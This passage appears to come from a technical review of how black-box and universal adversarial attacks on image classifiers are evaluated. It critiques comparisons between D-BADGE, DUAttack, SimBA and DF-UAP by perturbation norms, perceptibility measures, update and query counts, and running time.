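DUAttack's perturbation is almost as large as the limit allows. Its norm on VGG19 is 554.24, and if even one of the 3,072 values were zero, the norm could not exceed 554.17. Nearly every value must therefore be at the positive or negative limit. D-BADGE's norm is always about a quarter below the maximum, and DF-UAP's is even lower.

Dividing an l2-norm by √d gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which gives large changes more weight than the ordinary mean does. For changes of 10 and 0, for example, it is 7.1 rather than 5. On ResNet18, it is 6.1 for DF-UAP, 7.1 for SimBA, 7.4 for D-BADGE and 9.8 for DUAttack, on the scale from 0 to 255. This average does not show how the changes are distributed. D-BADGE would have the same norm if it changed 54% of the values by the full 10 and left the rest alone. For comparison, changes spread evenly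 between −10 and 10 have a root-mean-square of 5.8 and an l2-norm of 320, not far below DF-UAP's 338.45.

An l2 limit only loosely limits the largest single change. In their supplement, Yu and colleagues also report running D-BADGE on ResNet18 with limits on the l2-norm. With a limit of 400, the largest change was 24.58, although a perturbation with that l2-norm could keep every change to 7.2. The D-BADGE perturbation in the main comparison has nearly the same l2-norm, 409.05, but its largest change is 10.

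### Image size, pixel scale and relative norms

Wu and colleagues report that DUAttack's perturbations against the network VGG16 had an average l2-norm of 13.23 on CIFAR-10 and 3,911.77 on ImageNet. The ImageNet norm is almost 300 times as large, but DUAttack didn't necessarily alter the ImageNet photographs 300 times as much.

Changing every value by the same amount produces an l2-norm about seven times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, because the images are larger. Networks for ImageNet usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values. The norm grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388 for these images and 55 for CIFAR-10. An l∞ limit of 10 therefore allows an l2-norm of up to 3,880 on ImageNet.

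The same calculation shows that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' l2 limit is stricter than their l∞ limit, although each is about 4% of the average image's size measured in the same norm. The l2 limit of 2,000 keeps the average change per value to at most 5.2, while the l∞ limit allows an average of up to 10. DUAttack's ImageNet perturbation averages 10.1, so it would exceed both limits.

The rest of the gap between 13.23 and 3,911.77 has to do with the scale of the pixel values, which readers need to know to interpret a norm. Some researchers leave pixel values between 0 and 255, while others rescale them to run from 0 to 1, from −0.5 to 0.5 or from −1 to 1. Many also standardise them by subtracting the average of each colour over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. Dividing the pixel values by 255 also divides every norm by 255, so D-BADGE's 409.05 becomes 1.60 on a scale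 from 0 to 1. On a scale from −1 to 1 it is 3.21.

One remedy is to divide the perturbation's norm by that of a typical image. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) uses the dataset's average image norm, which is 7,381 for CIFAR-10 and 50,135 for ImageNet. DUAttack's perturbations have raw norms of 541.77 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, in the D-BADGE comparison, and 3,911.77 on ImageNet. These differ by a factor of seven, but the relative norms are similar, at 7.3% and 7.8%. The other relative norms on ResNet18 are 5.5% for D-BADGE, 5.3% for SimBA and 4.6% for DF-UAP.

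Multiplying all pixel values by a constant doesn't change the relative norm, but shifting the zero point does. Moving the scale from 0–1 to −0.5–0.5 raises the relative norm, because the perturbation's norm stays the same while the image's norm shrinks now that mid-grey counts as zero. Brightness also affects the relative norm, since a white image has a much larger norm than a dark one. Hirano and Takemoto found their perturbations almost imperceptible at 6% and 8% on ImageNet, except on whitish images, where they were partly visible. If they had divided by each image's own norm, those bright images would have had some of the lowest relative norms.

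Relative norms also help interpret DUAttack's l2-norm of 13.23 on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues mention the 0–255 scale for ImageNet but give no scale for CIFAR-10. The average change is 0.24 per value. On a scale from 0 to 255, this would be a quarter of one brightness level, about forty times less than DUAttack uses in the D-BADGE comparison, and it is hardly credible that so small a change fooled the network on 91.97% of images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change would be 61 brightness levels and the relative norm 46%, which anyone would notice. If the pixels were standardised, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of the full range, the change would be about 15 levels and the relative norm about 11%. Standardised pixels would fit better with the relative norm of 7.8% on ImageNet, but the paper does not establish which of these last two scales applies, and the perturbation sizes they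 imply differ by a factor of four.

### A limit, an objective or an outcome

The meaning of a low norm depends on the norm's role in the experiment. Wu and colleagues use it as a limit. DUAttack scales its perturbation to an l2-norm chosen in advance, about 4,000 on ImageNet, so a small norm is not evidence of a better attack. The reported norms mainly let the reader check that the competing attacks were allowed perturbations of similar size. SingularFool, a white-box universal attack in the same test, had a norm of 4,268.64, 9% more than DUAttack's, but fooled VGG16 less often.

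Other attacks actively minimise the norm. The best known is the CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which computes a separate perturbation v for each image x by minimising

‖v‖₂² + c · f(x + v)

The function f penalises perturbed images that do not yet receive the target label, and the constant c weights this penalty relative to the size of the perturbation. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Leveraging the Information of Gradients in Optimization-based Adversarial Attack*, tested a variant of this attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The variant and the original both succeeded on every image after a similar number of iterations, but the variant's average l2-norm was 0.856 and the original's was 3.220. With about seven times as many iterations, the original reduced its average to 1.876. The variant's lower norm is a real improvement, because both attacks tried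 to minimise the norm and neither sacrificed success rate to do so. The ratio between the norms is the same whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

The D-BADGE comparison measures the l2-norm, but an attack gains nothing by changing a value less than the l∞ limit allows. DUAttack's high l2-norms therefore don't show that it needs such large perturbations. It might do nearly as well with smaller ones, but finding out would take a separate test.

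Some of the difference may come from how an attack brings the perturbation back within the limit after a step. It can cut off every value above 10, as DF-UAP does, or multiply the whole perturbation by one factor so that the largest value becomes 10. Suppose a step leads to the changes (5, 10, 20). Cutting off gives (5, 10, 10), with an l2-norm of 15, while scaling gives (2.5, 5, 10), with a norm of 11.5. Yu and colleagues' formula for D-BADGE scales the perturbation. DUAttack's perturbations look more like the result of cutting off, since repeated steps would then push one value after another to the limit. DUAttack's inventors designed it for an l2 limit, and Yu and colleagues do not describe how they adapted it to an l∞ limit.

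A low norm can also mean that an attack is failing. SimBA has the two smallest norms in the comparison, 90.10 on Swin-T and 117.27 on ViT-T. It also has the two lowest success rates, 17.86% of images on Swin-T and 23.36% on ViT-T. Its perturbation probably stays small on these networks because few changes lower the correct class's score.

### When the measured norm is not the norm of the perturbation

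Image values must lie between 0 and 255. If a perturbation adds 10 to a value of 250, clipping reduces the result to 255 and the actual change to 5. The distance between the original and the adversarial image is then smaller than the norm of the stored perturbation. For example, if 20% of an image's values are 255 and a perturbation adds or subtracts 10 at random, clipping removes half of the changes to those values, and the l2-norm of the change falls from 554 to 526.

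Wu and colleagues appear to measure the l2-norm after clipping. They average the distance between each original image and its adversarial version. For the DUAttack perturbation computed on VGG16, they report an average of 13.23 when it attacks VGG16 and 13.27 when it attacks ResNet50. A universal perturbation has only one norm, so the two averages probably come from different sets of images, which clipping affected differently. On ImageNet, the average of about 3,912 is 2% below the chosen norm of about 4,000, which is also consistent with measuring after clipping.

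Yu and colleagues also define the l2-norm as the distance between the original and the adversarial image, and D-BADGE clips its adversarial images. But DUAttack's l2-norm of 554.24 on VGG19 is too high for clipped images, because CIFAR-10 contains many images with very bright or very dark areas, where clipping would reduce the norm. For DUAttack, at least, either the reported figure is the norm of the stored perturbation or the images were not clipped. Measuring the norm before rather than after clipping can by itself produce a difference of a few percent between two papers.

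For image-specific attacks, the average norm also depends on which images it includes. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues average over successes only, which can make a weaker attack look better. Suppose attack A succeeds on the easiest 40% of images with a norm of 100 each and fails on the rest. Attack B matches A on those images and also succeeds on the other 60%, with a norm of 300 each. The average over successes is 100 for A and 220 for B, although B is at least as good on every image. Averaging over all images does not solve the problem, because A's result then depends on whether a failure counts as zero or as the size of the perturbation when the attack stopped. It is fairer to compare the norms only on images where both attacks succeed, or to treat a failure as an infinitely large norm and report the median, which here would be 300 for B and infinite for A.

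Sometimes the quantity under the limit is not a change in pixel values at all. Ye, Hang and colleagues (2025), in *An Enhanced Zeroth-Order Stochastic Frank-Wolfe Framework for Constrained Finite-Sum Optimization*, test a black-box optimisation method on universal attacks, with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5. Their adversarial image is

x′ = ½ · tanh(tanh⁻¹(2x) + s)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and tanh⁻¹ reverses it. The formula applies tanh⁻¹ to each pixel value, adds the variable s and applies tanh to the result. This keeps every pixel in the valid range, so the attack needs no clipping. The limit applies to the l2-norm of s, which may be at most 5 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

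The formula at least halves every change, so when s has a norm of 5, the true distance between the images is at most 637.5 on the usual 0–255 scale, and usually less. Treating the 5 as a pixel norm would give 5 × 255 = 1,275, more than twice what an l∞ limit of 10 allows. The true distance also depends on the image. If s is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, each gets 0.09, which raises a mid-grey value by about 11.5 brightness levels and a value of 242 by only 2, and leaves pure black and pure white unchanged. The same s therefore changes the pixels of each image differently, and the perturbation is universal only on the stretched scale. To compare this attack with D-BADGE, Ye and colleagues would have to report the distance between the original and adversarial images.

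### Does a larger norm mean a more visible perturbation?

Yu and colleagues call the norm "an intuitive evaluation metric" for how recognisable a perturbation is to humans. This is broadly right for different strengths of the same attack. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests perturbations meant to stop image generators from imitating a person's photographs. Twenty-six volunteers tried to pick the perturbed photograph from pairs of face photographs, under l∞ limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They did no better than chance at 4/255, and the perturbations became easier to find as the limit rose.

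The link between norm and visibility is much looser across different kinds of perturbation. D-BADGE's norm of 409.05 corresponds to changing every value by about 7.4, some up and some down, which looks like a faint texture over the whole image. Adding 7.4 to every value gives the same norm but only brightens the picture by 3%. Turning a single black pixel light grey also gives a norm of 409, but the pixel would stand out as a dot. The l2-norm adds up squared changes regardless of where they are. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) similarly notes that slightly rotating or shifting a whole image is almost impossible to see but produces a large norm, because most pixels get a neighbour's value.

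*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tests this by measuring how strong a change must be before people just notice it. If people judged by the l2-norm, every kind of change would become noticeable at the same norm. On one image, however, the median l2-norm at which people noticed the change was about 1,049 for a perturbation from a standard gradient attack and about 4,402, roughly four times as large, for one of the study's "RGB-Box" changes. The l∞-norm did no better. On another image, the medians for two different box changes were 35 and 12.

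The l∞ limits common in attack papers hide similar differences. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a user study of four attacks on models that process images and text, all with an l∞ limit of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, AnyAttack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. All 40 images were perturbed, so these figures rank the attacks but do not show how often a viewer would notice each one. DUAttack's stripes and D-BADGE's checked pattern could also differ in how perturbed they look, but Yu and colleagues did not test them on viewers.

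Many papers now also report measures meant to reflect human vision more closely. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, lists three common ones. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the largest possible pixel value with the average size of the change. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the original and perturbed images, and is 1 when they are identical. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal activations for the two images, and is lower when they are more similar.

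These measures are most useful next to a familiar reference. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that its perturbations reach their l∞ limit of 8/255 and have a mean LPIPS of 0.067. For comparison, saving an image as a high-quality JPEG gives 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gives 0.074. The paper therefore calls the perturbation small but not invisible. At the same limit, the images in *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated pictures, have a mean LPIPS of 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the distortion varies widely from image to image. Increasing the limit to 32/255 raises mean LPIPS to 0.40 and lowers SSIM from 0.85 to 0.47.

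None of the three measures can fully replace a human viewer. *Anti-I2V* (2026) changes colours in a way meant to be hard to notice, yet its perturbations have a lower SSIM than those of all five methods it is compared with. The paper attributes this to a flaw in SSIM and PSNR. That explanation is plausible, but it favours the paper's own method and is not supported by a viewer test. The evidence on LPIPS is mixed. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the best version of LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with human judgements of adversarial examples, and even a version based on an untrained network did better than the l2-norm. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected human ratings of attacks that have no norm limit and compared 15 image measures with them. TOPIQ agreed best with the ratings overall, but its correlation was rarely above 0.3. The two results may be compatible, because *SCOOTER* ranks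 individual images, while the older study covers several attacks at three strengths each, and differences in strength are easier to detect.

The largest set of norms reported together with SSIM and PSNR comes from medical imaging. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven image-specific attacks on seven networks and four medical image datasets, with l∞ limits from 2/255 to 32/255. Across 3,500 combinations, the l2-norm had a correlation of −0.96 with SSIM and −0.92 with PSNR. Its rank correlation with PSNR, based only on the order of the values, was exactly −1.

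That last result follows from the definition. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 · √d / ‖v‖₂)

so for images of one size, PSNR always falls when the l2-norm rises. D-BADGE's 409.05 on ResNet18 is a PSNR of 30.8 decibels and DUAttack's 541.77 is one of 28.3, which adds nothing to the norms themselves. SSIM does measure something different, but here the limits vary sixteenfold, and almost any measure of damage would follow such a range. The correlation does not show that SSIM and the l2-norm agree on two attacks at the same limit, or that either agrees with a radiologist.

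Curl and colleagues put more weight on another finding, that the success rate has almost no correlation with the l2-norm (0.03), SSIM (−0.11) or PSNR (−0.04). When the limit rose from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate of transferred attacks on convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. They conclude that success and perturbation size are largely independent. However, they used networks trained on ImageNet without further training on medical images, and they counted every image misclassified after the attack as a success. A network not trained to tell tissue types apart would misclassify most images even without an attack, so the success rate would be high at the smallest limit and could hardly rise. In D-BADGE's own tests, which used networks trained for their task, success rose with every increase in the norm limit.

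## Number of updates and number of queries

The number of updates can show how well an attack chooses its steps, provided that each step uses about the same resources. Yu and colleagues define the metric as the number of changes an attack needs to reach a certain success rate, and they interpret fewer changes at a similar success rate as a sign of better directions. But the metric doesn't measure the resources each change uses. For a black-box attacker, the main resource is usually queries, since a service can charge for each one, cap their number or block users who send too many.

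### Fixed targets and fixed budgets

Attacks can be compared by the fewest updates they need to reach a fixed success rate, such as 80%, or by the success rate they reach after a fixed number of updates. Yu and colleagues' definition describes the first method, but they gave D-BADGE and DUAttack a fixed number of updates. Both attacks stop after 156,000 updates on all five victim models, which matches a schedule of 800 passes through the training images in 195 batches of 256. An arrow in the results table marks lower update counts as better, but the count for these two attacks was set in advance, and only the success rate was measured.

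The two designs can rank attacks differently. Suppose attack A reaches 80% after 20,000 updates and then levels off at 84%, while attack B needs 100,000 updates to reach 80% but gets to 86% after 156,000. With a budget of 156,000 updates, B's success rate is two points higher. With a target of 80%, A needs a fifth as many updates as B, but with a target of 85%, A has no update count because it never reaches the target. D-BADGE and DUAttack finish less than a point apart on ResNet18, but either could have been far ahead earlier in the run. The whole curve S(t) would show whether one was. Yu and colleagues plot such curves only for ViT-T, and only to compare five optimisation rules for their own attack.

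Update counts are more informative for comparing the two versions of D-BADGE. On ResNet18, the two-sided August version reached 85.88% with half as many updates as the March version took to reach 79.76%. Both versions pass each image through the victim model twice per update, so if the batch size was the same, the August version's updates were more effective without using more queries per update.

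### What counts as an update

A high update count can mean that an attack is failing. SimBA stops working on an image as soon as the label changes, but on an image it cannot fool, it continues until it runs out of directions. Its average count is therefore lowest on MobileNet v2 (1,430 updates per image), where it succeeds most often, and highest on Swin-T (2,600), where it succeeds least often.

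SimBA's count also seems to include directions that it tried and discarded, which leave the perturbation unchanged. T accepted steps of size ε give an l2-norm of √T · ε, and T is at most 3,072 because a CIFAR-10 image has only that many perpendicular directions. SimBA must therefore have used steps of at least 7.1 to reach its average norm of 393.52 on ResNet18. At that step size, an average of 2,600 accepted steps on Swin-T would give an average norm above 300, but the table gives 90.10. Most of those 2,600 "updates" therefore changed nothing, unless the step size differed between networks or the average norm excludes failed images.

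In some white-box attacks too, it is unclear what counts as an update. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduces SGA, which takes a series of trial steps on a temporary copy of the perturbation before each update. It then changes the stored perturbation once, using the sum of the gradients from these steps. With VGG16 as the victim, each update involves 100 trial steps. A run over 10,000 images, with batches of 250 and 20 passes, makes 800 updates, or about 80,800 if the trial steps count as well.

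Liu and colleagues gave SGA the same number of updates as SPGD, the simple gradient attack it builds on. But on VGG16, each SGA update computes 1,000 image gradients, compared with SPGD's 250. With the same loss function, SGA changed 98.04% of labels and SPGD changed 93.45%. We can't tell from equal update counts whether this gain comes from a better method or from four times as many gradients. Liu and colleagues therefore ran another version that computed as many gradients as SGA but kept the temporary copy of the perturbation instead of summing the gradients. It did markedly worse than SGA, so the way SGA combines the gradients matters.

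### From updates to queries

For D-BADGE and DUAttack, the conversion to queries is simple:

queries = updates × batch size × queries per image in each update

For each update, D-BADGE tests two perturbations on every image in a batch of 256, so its 156,000 updates take 156,000 × 256 × 2 = 79,872,000 queries, or about 80 million. It compares the victim model's outputs with the true labels, which the attacker must already have, so it does not query the unperturbed images. DUAttack also tests two perturbations per batch, and Yu and colleagues state that it used the same number of queries.

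Each training image therefore passes through the victim model about 1,600 times. Computing this perturbation would cost about $120,000 at the $1.50 per thousand queries that Guo and colleagues paid for Google Cloud Vision.

SimBA made 19.1 million updates for the 10,000 test images on ResNet18, or about 1,910 per image. If each update tries one direction, it takes one query when the first sign lowers the score and two otherwise, so the total is between 19 and 38 million queries. Guo and colleagues' average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update would put the total near 28 million. D-BADGE needs less than a hundredth of SimBA's updates, but two to four times as many queries.

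A universal attack pays for its queries once, and applying the finished perturbation to another image costs nothing. An image-specific attack pays again for every image. If the universal attack takes Q queries in total and the image-specific attack takes c queries per image, their costs are equal at

n = Q / c

images. On ResNet18, n is between 79.9 million / 3,820 and 79.9 million / 1,910, or roughly 21,000 to 42,000 images. The test set has only 10,000. The same calculation for all five networks gives these ranges:

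| Victim model | SimBA updates per image | SimBA's ASR | Break-even (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v2 | 1,430 | 81.79% | 28,000–56,000 |
| ResNet18 | 1,910 | 78.25% | 21,000–42,000 |
| VGG19 | 1,980 | 49.44% | 20,000–40,000 |
| ViT-T | 2,330 | 23.36% | 17,000–34,000 |
| Swin-T | 2,600 | 17.86% | 15,000–31,000 |

These ranges assume that new images are about as hard to attack as the test images and that the victim model stays the same. If SimBA's count left out the discarded directions, each counted update took more queries than assumed, and the break-even point would come sooner. The calculation also treats all queries as equal, although SimBA's queries return scores and D-BADGE's return only labels.

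Dividing by all attacked images also does not account for how many of the attacks succeed. On Swin-T, SimBA uses 26 to 52 million queries to change 1,786 labels, or about 14,600 to 29,100 queries per success. D-BADGE changes 6,570 labels there at about 12,200 queries per success, so it already needs fewer queries per success than SimBA on the 10,000 test images. On ResNet18 it needs more, about 9,300 compared with SimBA's 2,400 to 4,900.

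The formula does not work for DF-UAP, which uses the model's gradients and doesn't depend on queries. Each update is a complete run of DeepFool, which can take several rounds, each computing gradients for several classes. DF-UAP also checks every training image, but makes no update for those its perturbation already fools. Its 442,000 updates on ResNet18 are therefore a poor measure of how much computation it needed.

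### The batch-size experiment

The number of queries per D-BADGE update depends on the batch size, which the attacker can choose. For the August version, Yu and colleagues tested six batch sizes on ResNet18 and adjusted the number of passes through the training images to keep the number of updates close to 200,000. The query counts in the last column are calculated with the formula.

| Images per batch | Passes | Updates | ASR | Queries (millions) |
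|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200,000 | 21.03% | 0.4 |
| 32 | 128 | 199,936 | 83.39% | 12.8 |
| 64 | 256 | 199,936 | 86.97% | 25.6 |
| 128 | 512 | 199,680 | 85.99% | 51.1 |
| 256 | 1,025 | 199,875 | 87.71% | 102.3 |
| 512 | 2,061 | 199,917 | 87.40% | 204.7 |

With one image per batch, the attack does only about ten percentage points better than random noise, which succeeded on 10.53% of images. Increasing the batch size to 32 brings most of the improvement. Beyond 64 images, the success rate varies by less than two points while the number of queries grows eightfold. The dip at 128 suggests that differences of about a point in this range are mostly due to chance.

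Yu and colleagues say that success rises with batch size at a similar number of updates. This is true of the small batches, but the experiment doesn't show which batch size makes the best use of queries. Fixing the number of updates favours large batches because they use more queries per update. The 12.8 million queries that allow 200,000 updates with batches of 32 images would allow only 25,000 with batches of 256, and the table doesn't show how far D-BADGE would get in 25,000 updates.

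Even so, the table suggests that D-BADGE needed far fewer than the 80 million queries it used in the main comparison. The run with batches of 64 succeeded on 86.97% of images, compared with 85.88% in the main comparison, and used about a third of the queries. The run with batches of 32 succeeded on 83.39%, compared with 78.25% for SimBA on the same network, and used fewer queries than even the lowest estimate for SimBA. With this batch size, the break-even point falls to between about 3,300 and 6,700 images. SimBA's advantage in queries on ResNet18 therefore depends on Yu and colleagues' choice of 256 images per batch.

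### Why larger batches give better updates

D-BADGE uses a sample of images to estimate whether a random change u helps or hurts. Suppose that 2.5% of all images fool the model only when u is added to the perturbation, and 1.5% only when u is subtracted. Adding u then gives a success rate one percentage point higher than subtracting it. A batch of one image shows no difference 96% of the time, and when there is a difference, it is in the wrong direction in three cases out of eight.

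In a batch of B images, u should lead by 0.01 · B images on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 · √B. For 32 images, the lead is 0.3 and the standard deviation 1.1, so the result is mostly chance. For 256 images they are 2.6 and 3.2, and for 512 images 5.1 and 4.5. The ratio of the lead to the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the batch size, so going from 256 to 512 images doubles the queries but improves the ratio by just 41%.

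D-BADGE also reduces noise by testing both signs on the same images. If it used separate batches of 256 images and the model still classified about half of them correctly, the difference between the two accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points, because one batch might contain easier images. With a shared batch, it is 1.25 points in this example.

White-box attacks have a similar problem, since the exact gradient can differ greatly from one image to the next. Liu and colleagues found that with larger batches, successive gradients in SPGD pointed in more similar directions and the perturbation fooled more images. Very large batches made the perturbation less effective again. They attribute this drop to the attack settling on a perturbation that fits the images used to compute it but works less well on others.

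### Why the number of pixels matters

A larger batch measures the effect of a direction more accurately, but it can't make a random direction a good one. To see how much this costs, suppose that the attacker can measure the slope along any direction exactly. Let g be the true gradient, with d values, and let u be a random direction. The measured slope is u · g, and the estimate of the gradient is (u · g)u. If the attacker averages the estimates from q directions, each with independent normally distributed values, a lemma in Ye and colleagues' analysis gives the expected squared error:

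((d + 1) / q) · ‖g‖²

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, and the error from a single direction is typically about 55 times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient would take 3,073 directions, one more than the number of pixel values, so the attacker could just as well measure each value separately. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, the error from one direction is about 388 times as long as the gradient. D-BADGE draws directions in which every value is either +δ or −δ, where δ is a small constant. This changes d + 1 to d − 1, which makes no practical difference.

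The formula is exact when the function is linear. *Stochastic Zeroth-order Optimization via Variance Reduction method* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) uses a bound that also covers curved functions. Under this bound, the expected squared error from one direction is at most 2(d + 4) · ‖g‖², plus a term that vanishes as the test step shrinks. The error again grows in proportion to the number of pixel values.

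D-BADGE relies on these errors averaging out over its 156,000 updates, which provide about 51 random directions for every pixel value.

Errors from sampling images and from sampling directions appear together in a bound by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *ZO-AdaMM*. With B images and q directions per update, the variance of the estimate is at most of the order of

d/B + d²/q

Raising B reduces only the first term. D-BADGE uses 256 images but a single direction, so adding images leaves its second term unchanged. This could explain why going from 256 to 512 images brought no improvement. However, the bound gives only an order of magnitude, and it assumes a smooth function, whereas the share of correct labels changes in jumps. More directions per batch might help D-BADGE more than more images would, but Yu and colleagues' batch-size experiment does not test this.

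The same theory shows that an iteration count can be misleading. In Ye and colleagues' analysis of convex problems, which have no local minima to get stuck in, the bound on the number of iterations falls as the attack tests more directions per iteration, but the bound on the total number of queries stays the same. A researcher could thus report fewer iterations without reducing the number of queries. For problems with very many dimensions, the 2018 bounds of Liu and colleagues imply that a batch eight times as large halves the number of iterations but quadruples the number of queries. Both results are worst-case bounds, so neither predicts how many iterations or queries a particular attack will need.

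### When iterations can stand in for queries

Iteration counts are a fair measure of computation if every attack does the same work in each iteration. Zhang and colleagues could use them to compare their variant of the CW attack with the original because both take one step with the Adam optimiser per iteration and use the same early-stopping rule. On ImageNet, their variant reached an average l2-norm of 1.083 after 52 iterations, while the original still had a norm of 1.497 after 312. They give no iteration counts for two other attacks in the same table, I-FGSM and L-BFGS. An I-FGSM iteration only computes a gradient, while an L-BFGS iteration also searches for a good step length, so neither is comparable with an Adam step.

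Chen and colleagues compared their method, ZO-AdaMM, with three older score-based methods in a universal attack on the ImageNet network Inception v3. ZO-AdaMM combines gradient estimates from random directions with a variant of Adam, much as D-BADGE later did, but it uses the victim's scores. By design, every method tested ten random directions in each of 40,000 iterations, which made their iterations comparable. Their settings indicate one image per iteration, which requires 11 queries if the score of the starting point is reused for all ten directions, or 440,000 queries in total. The number of queries is then a fixed multiple of the number of iterations, so a plot against either has the same shape.

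The attacks minimised the squared l2-norm together with a penalty for images on which they had not yet succeeded. Chen and colleagues report the squared norm for pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5. The last column shows this figure converted to an unsquared l2-norm for pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Method | ASR | Squared l2-norm | l2-norm, 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-NES | 74% | 67.74 | 2,099 |
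| ZO-PSGD | 78% | 49.92 | 1,802 |
| ZO-SMD | 79% | 47.36 | 1,755 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 84% | 38.40 | 1,580 |

ZO-AdaMM has both the highest success rate and the smallest perturbation for the same number of queries, so its higher success rate did not come from a larger perturbation. Its lead in success rate is less certain than its lead in norm because the attack targeted only 100 images. Five percentage points are therefore five images, and the success rate was measured only on the images the attack targeted.

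A fair comparison requires well-chosen step sizes as well as equal queries per iteration, because a bad step size can waste most of an attack's updates. Chen and colleagues searched for the best step size for each method, and Ye and colleagues tuned it for each method and dataset.

Chen and colleagues also ran image-specific attacks and recorded how many iterations each needed for its first success, which is a fixed-target design. ZO-PSGD and ZO-AdaMM both succeeded on 78 of 100 images, and ZO-PSGD looks much faster, with an average of 112 iterations compared with 197. But ZO-PSGD's perturbations had an average squared norm of 60.32 at first success, compared with 23.77 for ZO-AdaMM. An attack that takes large steps can cross a decision boundary early, so the number of iterations to first success should be reported with the norm.

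### Plotting success against queries

If the number of queries per iteration varies, researchers can plot the success rate against queries directly. Ye and colleagues do this for their universal attack, ZSFW-DVR, where the plot is necessary because iterations differ so much in the queries they use. In some iterations, chosen at random, the attack estimates the gradient from all the images. In the others, it uses a small batch to estimate how much the gradient has changed since the last step. With their settings for CIFAR-10 (45,628 images, a batch size of 70, and 55 random directions), an iteration of the first kind takes about 5 million queries and one of the second kind takes 15,400. Two runs with the same number of iterations could therefore use very different numbers of queries.

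In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Ye and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 91.3%, using 45,628 images that it classified correctly. In a second experiment, they attacked a handwritten-digit network with an accuracy of 99.4%, using 1,131 correctly classified images of the digit 1. The success rate in both experiments is the share of these images that the network misclassifies when the finished perturbation is added.

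On both datasets, the curve for ZOFWSGD, an older method that uses small random samples throughout, rises quickly and then flattens. Ye and colleagues suggest that noise in its gradient estimates caused the same flattening in an experiment on a different task. ZSFW-DVR ends with the highest success rate, though AccSZOFW, an accelerated method, comes close on the digits. ZSFW-DVR also leads for a given number of queries on CIFAR-10. The final success rate alone would not show ZOFWSGD's fast start, which could matter to an attacker with few queries.

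These curves rank methods that attack the same images under the same limit. They can't be compared with D-BADGE's results, because Ye and colleagues use a score-based attack, limit the perturbation on a stretched pixel scale and measure success on the same images they used to compute the perturbation.

Some universal attacks use far fewer queries than D-BADGE. In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) queried each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once and reached a success rate of 74.1% on the test images. A second attack, with two queries per training image, reached 75.9%. The first attack used about 1/1,600 as many queries as D-BADGE, which used 80 million.

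Willmott and colleagues report results for two attacks on handwritten digits that each used 1,000 queries in total. The attack that queried each of 1,000 images once succeeded on 49.9% of test images, and the one that queried each of 500 images twice succeeded on 88.7%. Comparing two perturbations on the same image probably helps here, as it does for D-BADGE, but the two attacks also use different optimisation methods.

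The difference from D-BADGE on CIFAR-10 is too large to ignore, but it doesn't measure how much more efficient Willmott and colleagues' attack is. They allowed an l∞-norm of 16/255, 60% above D-BADGE's limit of 10/255, and their attack had access to the victim's scores. It also searched for a small tile of 48 values to repeat across the image, instead of 3,072 separate values, which makes the search much easier. The victim was a different network, and the success rate is the median of five runs and counts only images classified correctly before the attack. To find out how many queries D-BADGE could save, someone would have to run both attacks on the same network, with the same limit and the same access to scores, and record the success rate as the number of queries grows.

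## Wall-clock time

Wall-clock time is the elapsed time from the start of an attack to the finished perturbation or perturbations. It includes differences in time per update, which an update count leaves out, and computation between queries, which a query count leaves out. In the D-BADGE comparison on ResNet18, one update of DF-UAP took about 33 times as long as one update of SimBA. Wall-clock time also depends on the graphics card and on how efficient the code is, so it is the hardest of the four metrics to compare across papers.

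Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026) complain in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* that earlier studies of decision-based attacks "largely overlooked" running time and counted only queries. They point out that someone testing a network may want to find as many adversarial examples as possible in a limited time.

### A simple model of attack time

For an attack that repeats the same kind of update, the time is roughly

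time = updates × (queries per update ÷ queries answered per second + own computation per update)

Suppose an attack makes 100,000 updates with 500 queries each, the victim model processes 10,000 queries per second, and the attack's own computation takes 0.01 seconds per update. Each update then takes 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 seconds, so the whole attack takes 6,000 seconds.

An attack's budget or stopping rule determines the number of updates, and its design and batch size determine the queries per update. Throughput, the number of queries answered per second, depends on the victim model, the device it runs on and how many images it receives at once. It can vary even for one model on one device. For attacks on a model that answers questions about images, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports different times for equal numbers of queries, because some prompts led to longer answers.

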